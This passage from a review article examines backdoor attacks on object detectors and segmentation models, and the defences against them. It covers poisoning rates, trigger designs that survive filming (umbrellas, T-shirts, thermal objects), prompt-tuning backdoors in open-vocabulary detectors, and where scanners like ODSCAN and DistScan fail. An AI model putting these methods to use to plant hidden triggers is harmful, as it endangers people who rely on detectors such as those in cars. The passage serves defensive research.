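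The effect was largest on Faster R-CNN. In the traffic-sign test with fixed triggers, TDR fell from 85.7% with BadDet to 4.1% with the penalty. Together with the success rates, this means that the share of signs with a fully replaced label rose from 10–14% to 94–96%. Clean mAP also rose, from 48.7 to 54.0. On FCOS, TDR fell from 34.5% to 6.8%. DINO's TDR was already low with BadDet and fell from 5.8% to 2.0%.

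The comparison favours BadDet+ in two ways. Dunnett and colleagues poisoned 50% of the images for BadDet+, their own attack, but kept the other attacks at their original rates. For the traffic-sign tests, they also started BadDet+ from a detector already trained on clean traffic-sign data.

On FCOS and Faster R-CNN, control over training gave the attacker an advantage that extra poisoned images did not. Luo and colleagues' attack did not come close to BadDet+ on FCOS at any poisoning rate, and higher rates did more damage to clean mAP. BadDet+ improved steadily as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 30%, and worked best between 30% and 75%.

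Dunnett and colleagues go further and conclude that disappearance attacks need this control to be effective, but their DINO results contradict that. Deleting boxes alone hid 94.4% of signs, close to the 97.8% for BadDet+, and left clean mAP higher (56.3 compared with 53.2). An attacker who could only edit the data might therefore prefer a victim who uses DINO.

On YOLOv5, the penalty weakened the misclassification attack. Compared with the older attack, ASR fell from 96.6% to 92.0% and TDR rose from 3.1% to 7.5%. The formulas suggest that the penalty adds little because, with $\tau$ at zero, each term is identical to the binary cross-entropy that YOLOv5 already applies to classes the object does not belong to. Dunnett and colleagues argue that doubling this loss can push the scores to extremes and make the detector overfit. However, their explanation refers to a penalty weight of 1, while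 their main YOLOv5 experiments used 0.001, so it may not account for the results in the table. They conclude that a weight of zero, which removes the penalty, is best for misclassification on this detector. The penalty still helped the disappearance attack, raising its rate from 65% to 93%.

The paper also offers a proof that the penalty is enough to plant a backdoor. The proof assumes that the classifier is linear, with fixed features, and that the trigger's features are uncorrelated with ordinary ones. Under these assumptions, the penalty always lowers the true class's score on marked objects. The proof does not establish how far the score falls before the ordinary loss balances the penalty, so the experiments are better evidence.

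### Convolutions and transformers in segmentation

The segmentation networks in the BADSEG tests predict a label for each pixel, so they have no comparable matching step. Results also differ much less between these networks.

Three of the six networks that Zhang and colleagues attacked are convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Averaged over the four main BADSEG attacks on BDD100K, the success rate was 94.8% for ConvNeXt-T, 93.8% for PSPNet and 92.8% for DeepLabV3. The other three are transformers, which cut the image into patches and use attention to combine information from different patches. In ViT-B and DeiT-S, every patch can draw on every other patch, while Swin-T limits attention to local windows that shift from layer to layer. The table gives the share of victim pixels that received the attacker's label.

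| Attack | ViT-B | DeiT-S | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car becomes person | 91.9% | 91.5% | 93.8% |
| Car becomes road | 92.5% | 90.4% | 94.9% |
| Road becomes car | 97.1% | 96.8% | 98.2% |
| Sidewalk becomes road | 91.9% | 90.2% | 93.3% |
| Average of the four | 93.3% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

The averages for the two families overlap almost completely. Zhang and colleagues point out that Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T had similar results, and suggest that both pick up small triggers reliably because they process the image locally and at several scales. They argue that global attention in ViT-B and DeiT-S may dilute the signal from a small trigger.

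Results from the other convolutional networks weaken this explanation. DeepLabV3, for example, also processes the image locally, yet its average was slightly lower than ViT-B's. The networks also differ in size and earlier training. The paper gives only one result for each combination of network and attack, so a gap of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Attacks on a single marked car show the same pattern, with success rates of 89.3% on ViT-B, 88.7% on DeiT-S and 91.0% on Swin-T. Zhang and colleagues conclude from mIoU scores above 60 that the transformers still perform well on ordinary images. But they give no scores for unpoisoned versions of these three networks, so we can't tell how much the attacks reduced performance.

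### Segment Anything

Segment Anything returns a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to the chosen object, but no class, so an attacker cannot make it label a car as road. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the masks in the training data instead of the classes. As in their other attacks, they used a substitute model to search for an effective trigger.

Three versions of the segmentation attack were tested. Mask distortion changes the shape, position or extent of the mask and succeeded 91.3% of the time. Mask erasure makes the model return an empty mask and succeeded 90.8% of the time. Mask injection produces a mask where there is no object and succeeded 91.7% of the time. Erasure and injection closely resemble the disappearance and generation attacks on detectors, respectively.

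These three numbers are hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the paper, success means a victim pixel receives the target class, which cannot apply to a model without classes. Zhang and colleagues do not define success for masks. The problem is greatest for distortion, since a mask could be wrong by a few pixels or by half the object. They also report no mask scores on ordinary images, although they say the attacks preserve the model's usefulness.

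The experiment used the smallest version of SAM 2, the 2024 successor to the original Segment Anything, and a dataset of 2,187 images of vessels and their contents, mostly from chemistry laboratories. That is a narrow basis for the claim that large segmentation models remain vulnerable. SAM 2 can also follow an object through a video using information stored from earlier frames, but the experiment used only still images. In a video, that information might help the model recover an erased object, or one triggered frame might spoil the segmentation of later frames.

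### Detectors that take text

Ordinary detectors recognise a fixed list of classes, while open-vocabulary detectors detect the classes a user names in a text prompt, such as "cat. dog. horse." One of them, Grounding DINO, adds a language model to DINO and calculates a confidence score for each class by comparing image features with the features of the class name.

To poison an open-vocabulary detector's original training data, an attacker would need access to an enormous collection of images and text. Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, consider a customer who has a few hundred labelled images and pays a contractor to adapt the finished detector to them. The contractor leaves the detector's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra input vectors, a method called prompt tuning. These vectors improve performance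 on the customer's images but can also carry a backdoor, which the customer would not find by comparing the detector's weights with the published ones.

The attack, called TrAP, adds vectors to both the image and text parts of the detector. The contractor trains them together with the trigger pattern $\delta$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, s, y; \theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x \oplus \delta, s, y^{*}; \theta)\big]$$

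Here $\theta$ stands for everything the contractor trains apart from the trigger, $s$ is the text prompt, $x \oplus \delta$ is the image with triggers on the chosen objects, and $y^*$ is the altered annotation. The trigger is a fifth as wide and tall as the object for the first ten passes through the data, and a tenth for the last five. The contractor trains about 0.2 million parameters, compared with 21 to 36 million when Raj and Arora retrained parts of the detector. Prompt tuning also had a higher success rate on a dataset of vehicles, at 79% compared with 67% to 74% for retraining.

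Raj and Arora tested misclassification attacks on two open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding DINO and GLIP, using six small datasets. The table gives ASR, followed by mAP on ordinary and triggered images.

| Dataset | Grounding DINO: ASR | Grounding DINO: mAP | GLIP: ASR | GLIP: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 79% | 64.9 / 15.2 | 89% | 62.2 / 5.8 |
| Aquarium | 88% | 48.0 / 17.3 | 96% | 50.9 / 6.0 |
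| Aerial drone | 83% | 46.0 / 9.6 | 89% | 38.4 / 7.5 |
| Shellfish | 75% | 58.5 / 16.5 | 84% | 53.9 / 6.1 |
| Thermal | 92% | 78.2 / 55.0 | 96% | 75.8 / 37.5 |
| Mushrooms | 100% | 90.2 / 82.3 | 100% | 90.2 / 35.1 |

On the mushroom images, the attack has a 100% success rate against both detectors, but mAP on triggered images is 82.3 for Grounding DINO and 35.1 for GLIP. If every triggered mushroom had lost its true label, all classes except the attacker's target class would have scored zero, and mAP could not have exceeded 50 even with only two classes. Grounding DINO must therefore have kept the correct label on many mushrooms alongside the false one. GLIP's score is low enough that the attack could have replaced every label.

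This result is the opposite of what the matching hypothesis predicts. Grounding DINO inherits DINO's one-to-one matching rule, while GLIP matches several predictions to each object. The two attacks also alter the text features differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the matching rule. Still, it is another case in which one-to-one matching did not remove the old label.

Raj and Arora found that attack success rate (ASR) was almost useless for disappearance attacks. It was 100% in nearly every test, including one where the attack tuned only the text. In that test, average precision for buses was 78.6 with and without the trigger, so the trigger had no visible effect. Raj and Arora warn that a detector can score 100% by always suppressing the class. In this test, though, average precision was as high as before tuning, so the detector probably still found the buses but with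 a confidence below 0.5, the minimum for a detection to count.

In the TrAP experiments, a disappearance attack counted as successful only if the trigger at least halved average precision for the chosen class and tuning improved performance on ordinary images. TrAP met this standard on five of the six datasets, and a version that tuned only the image part met it on four. On four datasets, the image-only version lowered average precision on triggered images more than TrAP did, so the advantage of tuning both parts is much clearer for misclassification.

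The backdoor depends partly on text, so the wording of the prompt can affect it. In the vehicle test, the trigger made the detector label other objects as buses. Changing "Bus" in the prompt to "A Bus" cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 4%, while mAP on ordinary images fell by only two points. But mAP on triggered images was just 29.4, compared with 62.9 without the trigger, so although the detector now rarely labelled the marked vehicles as buses, the trigger still stopped it from recognising many of them correctly.

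## Do the attacks work on real objects in front of a camera?

Most of the success rates so far come from tests in which researchers added the trigger to image files, so it had almost the same pixels as in training. To attack a model that uses a street camera, an attacker has to place an object such as a sticker or T-shirt in the scene, and its appearance changes as the camera moves.

### What a camera does to a trigger

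Distance and angle both change a trigger's size in the picture. A flat trigger of width $W$ at distance $d$, turned by an angle $\theta$ away from the camera, has an approximate width in pixels of

$$w \approx \frac{f\,W\cos\theta}{d}$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. Suppose that $f$ is 1,000 and a 6 cm sticker is on a sign 60 cm wide. At 5 metres, the sign is 120 pixels wide and the sticker 12. At 20 metres, they are 30 and 3 pixels wide. If the sign also turns by 60°, both lose half their width. The sticker covers the same share of the sign throughout, and digital tests can reproduce this by scaling the trigger to the object. But at 3 pixels wide, little of the sticker's pattern is left.

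For *DETOUR*, researchers trained DETR with a 50-pixel trigger in the top left corner of the image and tested it with triggers of different sizes. The attack succeeded 87% of the time at the original size, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels. Moving the trigger reduced success even more. When they trained detectors with triggers of 10 to 40 pixels in the same corner and tested 144 positions across the image, the average success rate was about 4%.

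Lighting, shadows, printing and motion blur also alter a trigger's colours and edges. *DETOUR* argues that triggers blended into the picture are especially fragile in these conditions. The nearly invisible patterns used by Shin and by Lu and colleagues would therefore probably not survive printing and filming.

### Scissors and a mobile phone

Luo and colleagues printed their trigger, attached it to a pair of scissors and a mobile phone, and photographed the objects with an iPhone. In the published examples, the backdoored Sparse R-CNN detects objects without the trigger but misses those with it.

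These pictures show that the attack can work outside an image file, but not how often. Luo and colleagues give no success rate and do not compare different distances, angles or lighting. They also report no results for an unpoisoned detector on the same marked objects. That comparison matters because, in their digital tests, the patch alone reduced Sparse R-CNN's accuracy more than the other detectors'. Gu and colleagues' 2017 demonstration, a stop sign with a Post-it note, was also a single example.

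### Traffic signs filmed from moving cars

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested real triggers on a much larger scale in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors in the Physical World*. They filmed traffic signs and vehicles from moving cars and drones, and attacked several types of detector. They found that the usual method of poisoning data with digital triggers, which works on classifiers, did not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world.

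Doan and colleagues point out that detectors often work in difficult conditions, such as when they look for traffic signs from a moving car. A sign may occupy only a small part of the frame, and the trigger on it is smaller still. If the detector has only seen the trigger as a clean digital square in training, it may have learned details that the camera does not reproduce.

Their remedy, Morph, adds images of real triggers to the training data so that the detector learns from triggers captured by a camera. The attacker collects pictures of objects with these triggers, divides each training image into a grid and inserts these objects into empty cells. Dunnett and colleagues point out that the attacker must build this extra collection and that the method depends on scenes with enough empty space.

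In some videos on the project's web page, the trigger makes a detector classify give-way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs. In others, the detector misses stop, give-way and T-junction signs.

### The same signs in 2026

Dunnett and colleagues compared several attacks using Doan and colleagues' images of real signs. They trained detectors with digital blue squares as triggers, then tested them on signs with physical triggers placed high, low or in both positions. The table gives the share of real signs that the detectors missed, first for detectors trained with triggers in the same position as in the test and then for those trained with triggers in random positions.

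| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, zero-sized boxes | 15.4% / 13.3% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 27.1% / 4.6% | 38.1% / 20.9% |
| Variant with deleted boxes | 14.5% / 14.7% | 0.5% / 0.6% | 70.3% / 71.7% | 35.5% / 20.1% |
| Morph | 15.2% / 12.5% | 7.7% / 2.6% | 54.9% / 53.8% | 50.7% / 46.0% |
| BadDet+ | 59.6% / 62.3% | 62.0% / 63.2% | 85.2% / 76.8% | 65.6% / 68.8% |

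When the positions matched, Luo and colleagues' attack hid between 0.5% and 38% of the real signs. Moving from digital to real triggers explains only part of this failure. The move made a large difference on FCOS and YOLOv5, where the attack had hidden more than 60% of signs with digital triggers. But on Faster R-CNN and DINO, the attack had already failed on most signs in the digital test.

BadDet+, which adds a penalty to the training loss, worked best on every detector, but its success rate was 13 to 34 percentage points lower than in the digital test. Deleting the boxes of marked signs, which requires no control over training, still hid 70% of real signs on DINO.

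When the trigger positions matched, Morph's success rates differed by no more than about 9 points between digital and real triggers. This fits the idea that training on real triggers helps a backdoor keep working on camera, but the backdoor was weak on FCOS and Faster R-CNN to begin with. Dunnett and colleagues also adapted Morph's disappearance attack to work on signs of any class, so the result may understate how well the original version works.

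They do not report how many of these signs an unpoisoned detector misses. With matching positions, the three older attacks each hid about 15% of the signs on FCOS, but the detector might have missed some or all of those signs anyway.

In the misclassification tests, real triggers often made detectors add the attacker's label but keep the true one. Each table cell lists ASR, then TDR, for detectors trained and tested with triggers in matching positions.

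| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet | 79.8% / 81.2% | 94.1% / 99.0% | 79.8% / 22.2% | 82.1% / 21.8% |
| Morph | 76.7% / 82.7% | 75.7% / 84.0% | 42.1% / 34.3% | 73.7% / 30.1% |
| BadDet+ | 85.2% / 44.4% | 89.8% / 26.8% | 81.5% / 18.5% | 67.7% / 30.9% |

BadDet made Faster R-CNN report the attacker's class on 94% of real signs, but the model still reported the true class on 99%, so the attack fully replaced the label on at most 1%. Even BadDet+ left the true label on 19% to 44% of signs, compared with 2% to 8% in the digital test. BadDet did better than BadDet+ on YOLOv5, as it had with digital triggers.

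Morph's success rate was higher on real signs than on digital ones for all four detectors. On DINO, for example, it was 42% on real signs and 22% on digital ones. This is further evidence that Morph's training images prepare a detector for real triggers.

### Clothes that hide the wearer

A sticker attack requires a flat surface and physical access to the object. Clothes are easier to bring into a scene, although the fabric folds as the wearer moves. The T-shirt attack began with a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an ordinary shirt bought at a market to hide its wearer from a detector. They filmed 19 videos that varied the wearer's movement, distance and angle, the folds in the fabric, and the lighting.

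Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, expanded this work into a dataset of about 11,800 annotated frames with T-shirts and hats as triggers. They tested attacks in which the attacker supplies poisoned data, trains the model for the customer, or supplies a pretrained model that the customer trains further.

In the pretrained-model tests, the attack succeeded 78% of the time on average against CenterNet, a detector that locates objects by their centre points, so further training did not reliably remove the backdoor. Ma and colleagues also found that an attacker who controls training can overcome difficulties faced by one who only supplies data, while keeping the poisoning rate just as low.

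*CIS-BA* describes limitations in the earlier T-shirt work. The attack had a range of about 10 metres, and the researchers added training samples from situations where it had performed poorly. A real attacker could do the same, but would need to know roughly where the victim's camera would be.

Attacks on detectors that use infrared images need a different kind of trigger. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin et al., 2024) attacked these detectors by controlling the temperature of objects. Its highest success rate was 98.2% in digital tests and 98.4% with a real thermal camera at a traffic intersection and in a car park. These are maximum rates, so they do not show how reliable the attack was across all conditions.

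### A person under an umbrella

The main trigger in *CIS-BA*, from December 2025, is a person holding an umbrella overhead. Any person and any umbrella will do, provided that their boxes satisfy

$$x_u^{\min} < x_p^{\min} < x_p^{\max} < x_u^{\max}, \qquad y_u^{\min} < y_p^{\min} < y_u^{\max}$$

where $u$ stands for the umbrella, $p$ for the person, and $y$ increases down the picture. The umbrella must extend past the person on both sides, and the top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's.

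For example, an umbrella might run from 100 to 220 pixels across and from 40 to 100 pixels down. A person whose box runs from 130 to 190 across and starts at 80 down satisfies the rule. If the person stretches out an arm and their box reaches 225, the rule no longer holds.

The attacker searches an existing dataset for pairs that fit and changes only their annotations. In COCO, the researchers found 3,645 pairs in 1,779 images, or 1.5% of the training set. They relabelled each person as a stop sign for the misclassification attack, or deleted the person's box for the disappearance attack. The attack became reliable once they had poisoned at least 0.9% of the images, so the arrangement must already be fairly common in the data.

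The researchers then filmed nine videos with an iPhone 13. In six, the person and umbrella satisfied the rule throughout. The table gives the share of frames with the intended error, first for misclassification and then for disappearance.

| Lighting | Distance | Viewing angle | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 1–11 m | −90° to 90° | 100% / 99.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Backlit corridor | 4–12 m | 0° | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
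| Strong sun | 3–9 m | −45° to 90° | 99.6% / 100% | 99.9% / 100% |
| Shade and strong sun | 4–8 m | 0° | 99.9% / 99.9% | 100% / 100% |
| Indoor | 5.5 m | −180° to 180° | 99.9% / 100% | 95.7% / 96.5% |
| Indoor | 1–17 m | 0° | 98.7% / 98.3% | 99.5% / 96.4% |

The rates are high because the detector can already recognise people and umbrellas from many angles and in different light, so it does not have to recognise a particular pattern. In the other three videos, the researchers varied the arrangement and swapped in a second person or umbrella, and average success stayed between 95.4% and 98.0%.

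The attack can also target both objects at once. YOLOv3 misclassified both in 99.99% of frames when the attack aimed for the wrong class, and missed both in 95.4% when it aimed to make them disappear. Making objects disappear was also harder than getting them misclassified in several of the digital tests.

The nine videos last less than five minutes in total, and neighbouring frames at 60 frames per second are almost identical, so the 17,100 frames amount to far fewer independent tests. There are also no results for an unpoisoned detector on the same videos, so we can't tell how often it would miss the person anyway.

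The false trigger rates, averaged over three videos, ranged from 0.47% to 3.92%. But in the video with the second umbrella, YOLOv8 misclassified the person in 11.0% of the frames that should not have triggered the attack. Most of the false triggers occurred in borderline cases, where the edges of the two boxes were nearly aligned.

Accidental triggers are a bigger problem for the attacker, since anyone who walks past under an umbrella can set off the backdoor. If COCO's 5,000 validation images resemble its training images, about 75 of them contain the trigger. These images barely affect the overall score, as mAP at a threshold of 0.5 fell by at most 0.9 points. But a customer who looked at pictures taken in the rain might notice people labelled as stop signs.

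In *Phantom*, Huo, Ran and colleagues (2026) also use interactions between objects as triggers. Their attack interferes with non-maximum suppression and can move boxes, change classes, or make objects appear or disappear. They report that it works in physical environments.

### A mug from several viewpoints

*DETOUR* (April 2026) trains a detector to recognise the trigger at different sizes, positions and viewing angles. The researchers photographed the trigger, a mug, from several sides and pasted these views into training images at random sizes and positions. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) had already varied the trigger's size to imitate distance. It also trained the detector on simulated camera noise chosen to make the trigger hard to recognise.

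*DETOUR* is a training-control attack, with poisoning rates of 30% for misclassification and 70% for disappearance. The next table compares it with a BadNets-style patch trained in one corner of the image. Each cell gives the success rate with a 50-pixel trigger in that corner, then the average over positions across the image.

| Intended error | BadNets-style patch | DETOUR |
|---|---|---|
| All objects become one class | 85.2% / 4.5% | 84.7% / 82.6% |
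| Each object moves to the next class | 84.8% / 7.3% | 83.1% / 79.1% |
| One class disappears | 99.6% / 9.7% | 99.8% / 99.4% |
| Everything disappears | 96.7% / 16.2% | 97.7% / 90.6% |
| False objects of one class appear | 100% / 27.4% | 100% / 99.6% |
| False objects of any class appear | 100% / 58.3% | 99.7% / 96.9% |

In the corner, the two attacks are about equally successful. Across the whole image, *DETOUR* averages 91%, compared with 21% for the patch. *DETOUR*'s average falls to 87% with a 70-pixel trigger.

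In the misclassification rates, an image counts as a success if the model gives at least one object a wrong class of the intended kind. An image with ten objects could therefore count even if nine kept their correct labels.

The researchers never filmed the mug in a test scene, which is the larger gap in the evidence. They pasted the trigger into the test images too, so the results show that the backdoor still works when the trigger's position, size and viewpoint change, but not that it works with real lighting, shadows or blur. Zhang and colleagues did test their basketball trigger with a real camera.

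It is also unclear which dataset the results come from. The paper names COCO, but it gives a training time of 764 seconds for ten passes over the unpoisoned data. COCO has 118,000 images, so that would mean processing about 1,500 a second on a single graphics card, which is implausibly fast for this detector. The timings probably come from a smaller dataset, and the examples use VOC class names such as "aeroplane" and "motorbike".

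### Segmentation models and classifiers

The evidence for segmentation attacks is harder to apply to real streets. Lan and colleagues designed their Influencer trigger to be printable, but the comparisons with the object-free attack and BADSEG used digital triggers. ConSeg's motorcycles are real objects, but the attacker pastes them into the image. These success rates therefore don't reflect the effects of printing and filming.

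Li and colleagues' 2021 tests with walls and grass suggest that real objects can activate a segmentation backdoor without anyone pasting a trigger into the image. But an attacker cannot easily move walls and grass, so these tests are weak evidence on whether a poster or sticker placed in a street would work.

Researchers have also used real objects such as glasses and hats to attack classifiers. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) point out that existing attacks of this kind need incorrect labels, which people can easily spot. They look for a way to keep the labels correct. In a classifier's input, one object often fills most of the frame, so the trigger is usually large enough to see clearly.

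## Do defences made for classifiers work here?

Researchers designed most backdoor defences for classifiers. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* points out that these defences share a single-label assumption. They are built for triggers that change the model's whole output, usually to the same wrong class whatever the picture shows. In a detector or segmentation model, the trigger may change the prediction for one object out of twenty, and the error may be that the model misses the object.

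### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. For each class $t$, the defender looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier label clean images as $t$:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta} \; \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $m$ is a mask that sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the image, and the last term penalises large masks. The search is run once for each class, so a ten-class model needs ten searches. Making a model label every picture "cat" normally takes a large patch. If a tiny one is enough for "cat" but not for any other class, the model probably has a backdoor.

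In 2021, Li, Li and colleagues argued that this approach becomes too expensive against their fine-grained attack on segmentation. Their trigger can turn people into palms and leave everything else alone, so a search for a patch that turns all classes into palms would fail. The defender has to try each victim class with each target class, and the cost grows with the square of the number of classes. With the 150 classes of ADE20K, that means 150 × 149 = 22,350 searches instead of 150. At one minute per search, the work would take fifteen and a half days instead of two and a half hours. (One attack can change several classes at once, but the defender only needs to find one of the changed pairs.)

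Cheng, Shen and colleagues, in *ODSCAN* (2024), agree that testing every victim-target pair is impractical for a detector, and they designed a scanner that avoids it. The scanner needs the model's weights and usually about 20 clean images per class. It first shortlists likely victims and targets from differences in behaviour that poisoning causes. It then searches for triggers only near existing objects, because a distant trigger rarely has a consistent effect.

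The scanner also treats several kinds of error as misclassification. The detector SSD produces 8,732 candidate boxes for a 300 × 300 image and reports about eight of them. When a trigger appears to move a car's box to the right, SSD has reclassified the original candidate as background and a neighbouring background candidate as "car". The search can therefore follow a few candidates instead of every possible movement.

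Cheng and colleagues entered their scanner, ODSCAN, in TrojAI, a competition run by the US research agency IARPA in which teams try to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Entries are scored by ROC-AUC, the probability that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. In round 13, on object detection, ODSCAN came first with 0.926, taking about seven minutes per model, and the runner-up scored 0.763. In the researchers' own tests, ODSCAN classified 94% of models correctly, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

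The computation needed to scan a detector therefore does not have to grow with the square of the number of classes. Some of ODSCAN's shortcuts depend on bounding boxes, which segmentation models do not have, but shortlisting likely class pairs might work for both kinds of model.

Luo and colleagues' untargeted attack is a harder test because its trigger hides objects of every class, whereas Cheng and colleagues define disappearance for one victim class. A search for a patch that hides buses should still find this trigger, but only if "bus" is shortlisted. When poisoning affects all classes alike, there might be no class that stands out enough to be shortlisted. Cheng and colleagues do not list this attack in their evaluation.

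In August 2026, *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* re-tested ODSCAN on 216 detectors with backdoors that affect whole scenes, and ODSCAN classified all of them as clean. The paper attributes this to the absence of victim and target classes, and adds that ODSCAN searches only for single-colour patches. The result does not show that ODSCAN would miss Luo and colleagues' trigger, because that trigger, a small white patch on the object it hides, fits ODSCAN's assumptions much better. However, ODSCAN averaged only 0.58 in 18 further settings, which included BadDet's attacks on individual objects.

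Django (2023) takes a similar approach. According to Dunnett and colleagues, it tries to synthesise changes to objects that activate the backdoor. Any such search must target a particular error. It could look for a patch that hides objects of every class, but a large enough patch also hides objects from a clean detector, so only an unusually small patch would be evidence of a backdoor.

### Signs of a backdoor on clean images

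A defender can avoid the search by looking for a backdoor's side effects on ordinary images. Module-inconsistency analysis (2024) measures how much the region-proposal and labelling stages of detectors like Faster R-CNN disagree, and treats strong disagreement as a sign of a backdoor. It does not work on one-stage detectors, and it assumes that the backdoor sits mainly in one of the two stages.

DistScan, the method proposed in the August 2026 paper, works on both kinds of detector. It looks at the boxes that a detector produces before non-maximum suppression deletes the duplicates. In a clean detector, the mix of classes among these boxes resembles the mix in the training data. The researchers found that backdoors distort this mix even on images without a trigger. They measure the distortion with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted class shares $P$ and the training shares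 $R$:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + R), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_c P_c \log\frac{P_c}{M_c}$$

Suppose 60% of the training objects are people, 30% are cars and 10% are buses, but the detector's early boxes are 75% people, 20% cars and 5% buses. With natural logarithms, $D$ is about 0.013, on a scale from 0 for identical shares to 0.69 for shares with no overlap. DistScan flags the model if $D$ exceeds a threshold.

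The defender needs a few hundred clean images, the early boxes and the class counts of the training data, but not the model's weights. Each result in the next table comes from 18 backdoored and 18 clean detectors, so random guessing would score 50%. The Sponge attack fills the scene with false boxes, and the Blinding attack leaves it with no boxes.

| Attack and dataset | DistScan, YOLOv5 | DistScan, Faster R-CNN | Module inconsistency, Faster R-CNN |
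|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, VOC | 100% | 97.2% | 50.0% |
| Sponge, COCO | 100% | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| Blinding, VOC | 100% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Blinding, COCO | 97.2% | 94.4% | 77.8% |
| Global misclassification, VOC | 100% | 91.7% | 86.1% |
| Global misclassification, COCO | 91.7% | 100% | 58.3% |

Module inconsistency failed on Sponge with a ROC-AUC of 0.00, whereas guessing would give about 0.5. Every clean model had a higher inconsistency score than every backdoored one, the opposite of what the measure's designers expected. A defender who flagged unusually low scores would therefore have separated the two groups perfectly.

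DistScan's figures are best cases because the researchers chose, for each method, the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the models being tested. They also describe a way to set the threshold from clean models alone. DistScan is also sensitive to the confidence level below which it ignores a box. On Faster R-CNN with COCO, raising this level from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut average accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%. Using random full images instead of cropped objects had a similar effect, lowering accuracy to 68.5%.

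The Blinding results show that DistScan can catch a disappearance attack with no victim and target pair. But Luo and colleagues' attacker, unlike Blinding's, only edits data and picks objects at random. If class $c$ has $r_c$ objects and the attacker removes a share $\rho$ of every class, the remaining class shares are

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,r_c}{\sum_k (1-\rho)\,r_k} = \frac{r_c}{\sum_k r_k}$$

which are the same as before. The altered annotations therefore give the detector no reason, on average, to favour one class over another. Training might still distort the mix in some other way, but DistScan's published tests do not include this attack.

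### When there is no box to inspect

Other defences examine the detector's output while it is in use. Chan and colleagues proposed one of the first, Detector Cleanse, in the same paper as their BadDet attacks. It uses the uncertainty of the detector's predictions to identify suspicious images, which the system then discards. TRACE, presented at the CVPR 2025 conference, measures how stable the predictions are. According to Dunnett and colleagues, it makes large changes to the background and tracks the detector's confidence in each object. That confidence stays nearly the same for an object with a trigger, because the detector is responding to the trigger rather than the surroundings.

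Both ideas suit errors that leave a box to examine. If a trigger makes the detector label a car as a person, the defence can test the "person" box, but if the car vanishes, there is no box at that place and no confidence score to track. The defence could examine the low-confidence boxes that the detector normally discards, or look for changes in how it detects neighbouring objects, but a precise attack doesn't affect those objects. Dunnett and colleagues did not test TRACE against their own disappearance attack.

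If a car discards a suspicious frame, it detects nothing for that moment, not even the objects the backdoor did not affect.

### Cleaning the image instead

*ODPure* (September 2026) tries to destroy the trigger and keep the picture usable. The defender needs neither the model's weights nor any training data, and the method has three steps:

1. It makes 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of damage such as blur, noise and artificial snow at three strengths.
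2. A diffusion model restores each copy. It was trained on ordinary photographs, so it tends to rebuild cars and people more faithfully than an artificial pattern.
3. The detector processes all 45 copies, and an algorithm groups overlapping boxes of the same class. A group normally needs at least ten boxes to count as an object, and its most confident box becomes the final detection.

The third step makes this approach promising against disappearance attacks, because the defender doesn't have to know the victim's class or find a suspicious box. If enough copies lose the trigger, the model detects the hidden object again.

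The tested attacks made people disappear. The table gives the share of people who were hidden before and after the defence, with three triggers.

| Detector and dataset | Chessboard | Poké Ball picture | White patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, VOC | 96.5% → 20.8% | 98.5% → 35.1% | 71.1% → 44.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 69.3% → 18.9% | 57.7% → 17.8% | 49.9% → 24.4% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 99.9% → 25.4% | 99.5% → 26.2% | 96.1% → 56.4% |
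| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 81.7% → 28.0% | 76.1% → 21.3% | 86.6% → 38.5% |

The white patch was the hardest to remove. It has no fine detail for blur or noise to destroy, and the diffusion model may treat what remains as part of the scene. The main text reports a reduction of over 60% even against this trigger, but the supplementary results show relative reductions of only 22% to 56% across the three kinds of attack.

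That matters for Luo and colleagues' attack, whose main trigger is also a white patch. ODPure's test blended the patch into the image at 50% opacity, while Luo and colleagues' patch fully replaces the pixels beneath it, which might make it even harder to remove. The attack in the test also hid only people, so ODPure has not been tested against an untargeted version.

ODPure removed every false object that the generation attack produced with the chessboard trigger. This is surprising because the voting rule should make false objects the harder case. A vanished person needs to reappear in only about ten of the 45 copies, but a false person has to disappear from at least 36. Trigger size may explain the result, since the generation attack used a 15 × 15 pixel chessboard and the disappearance attack used a 29 × 29 one.

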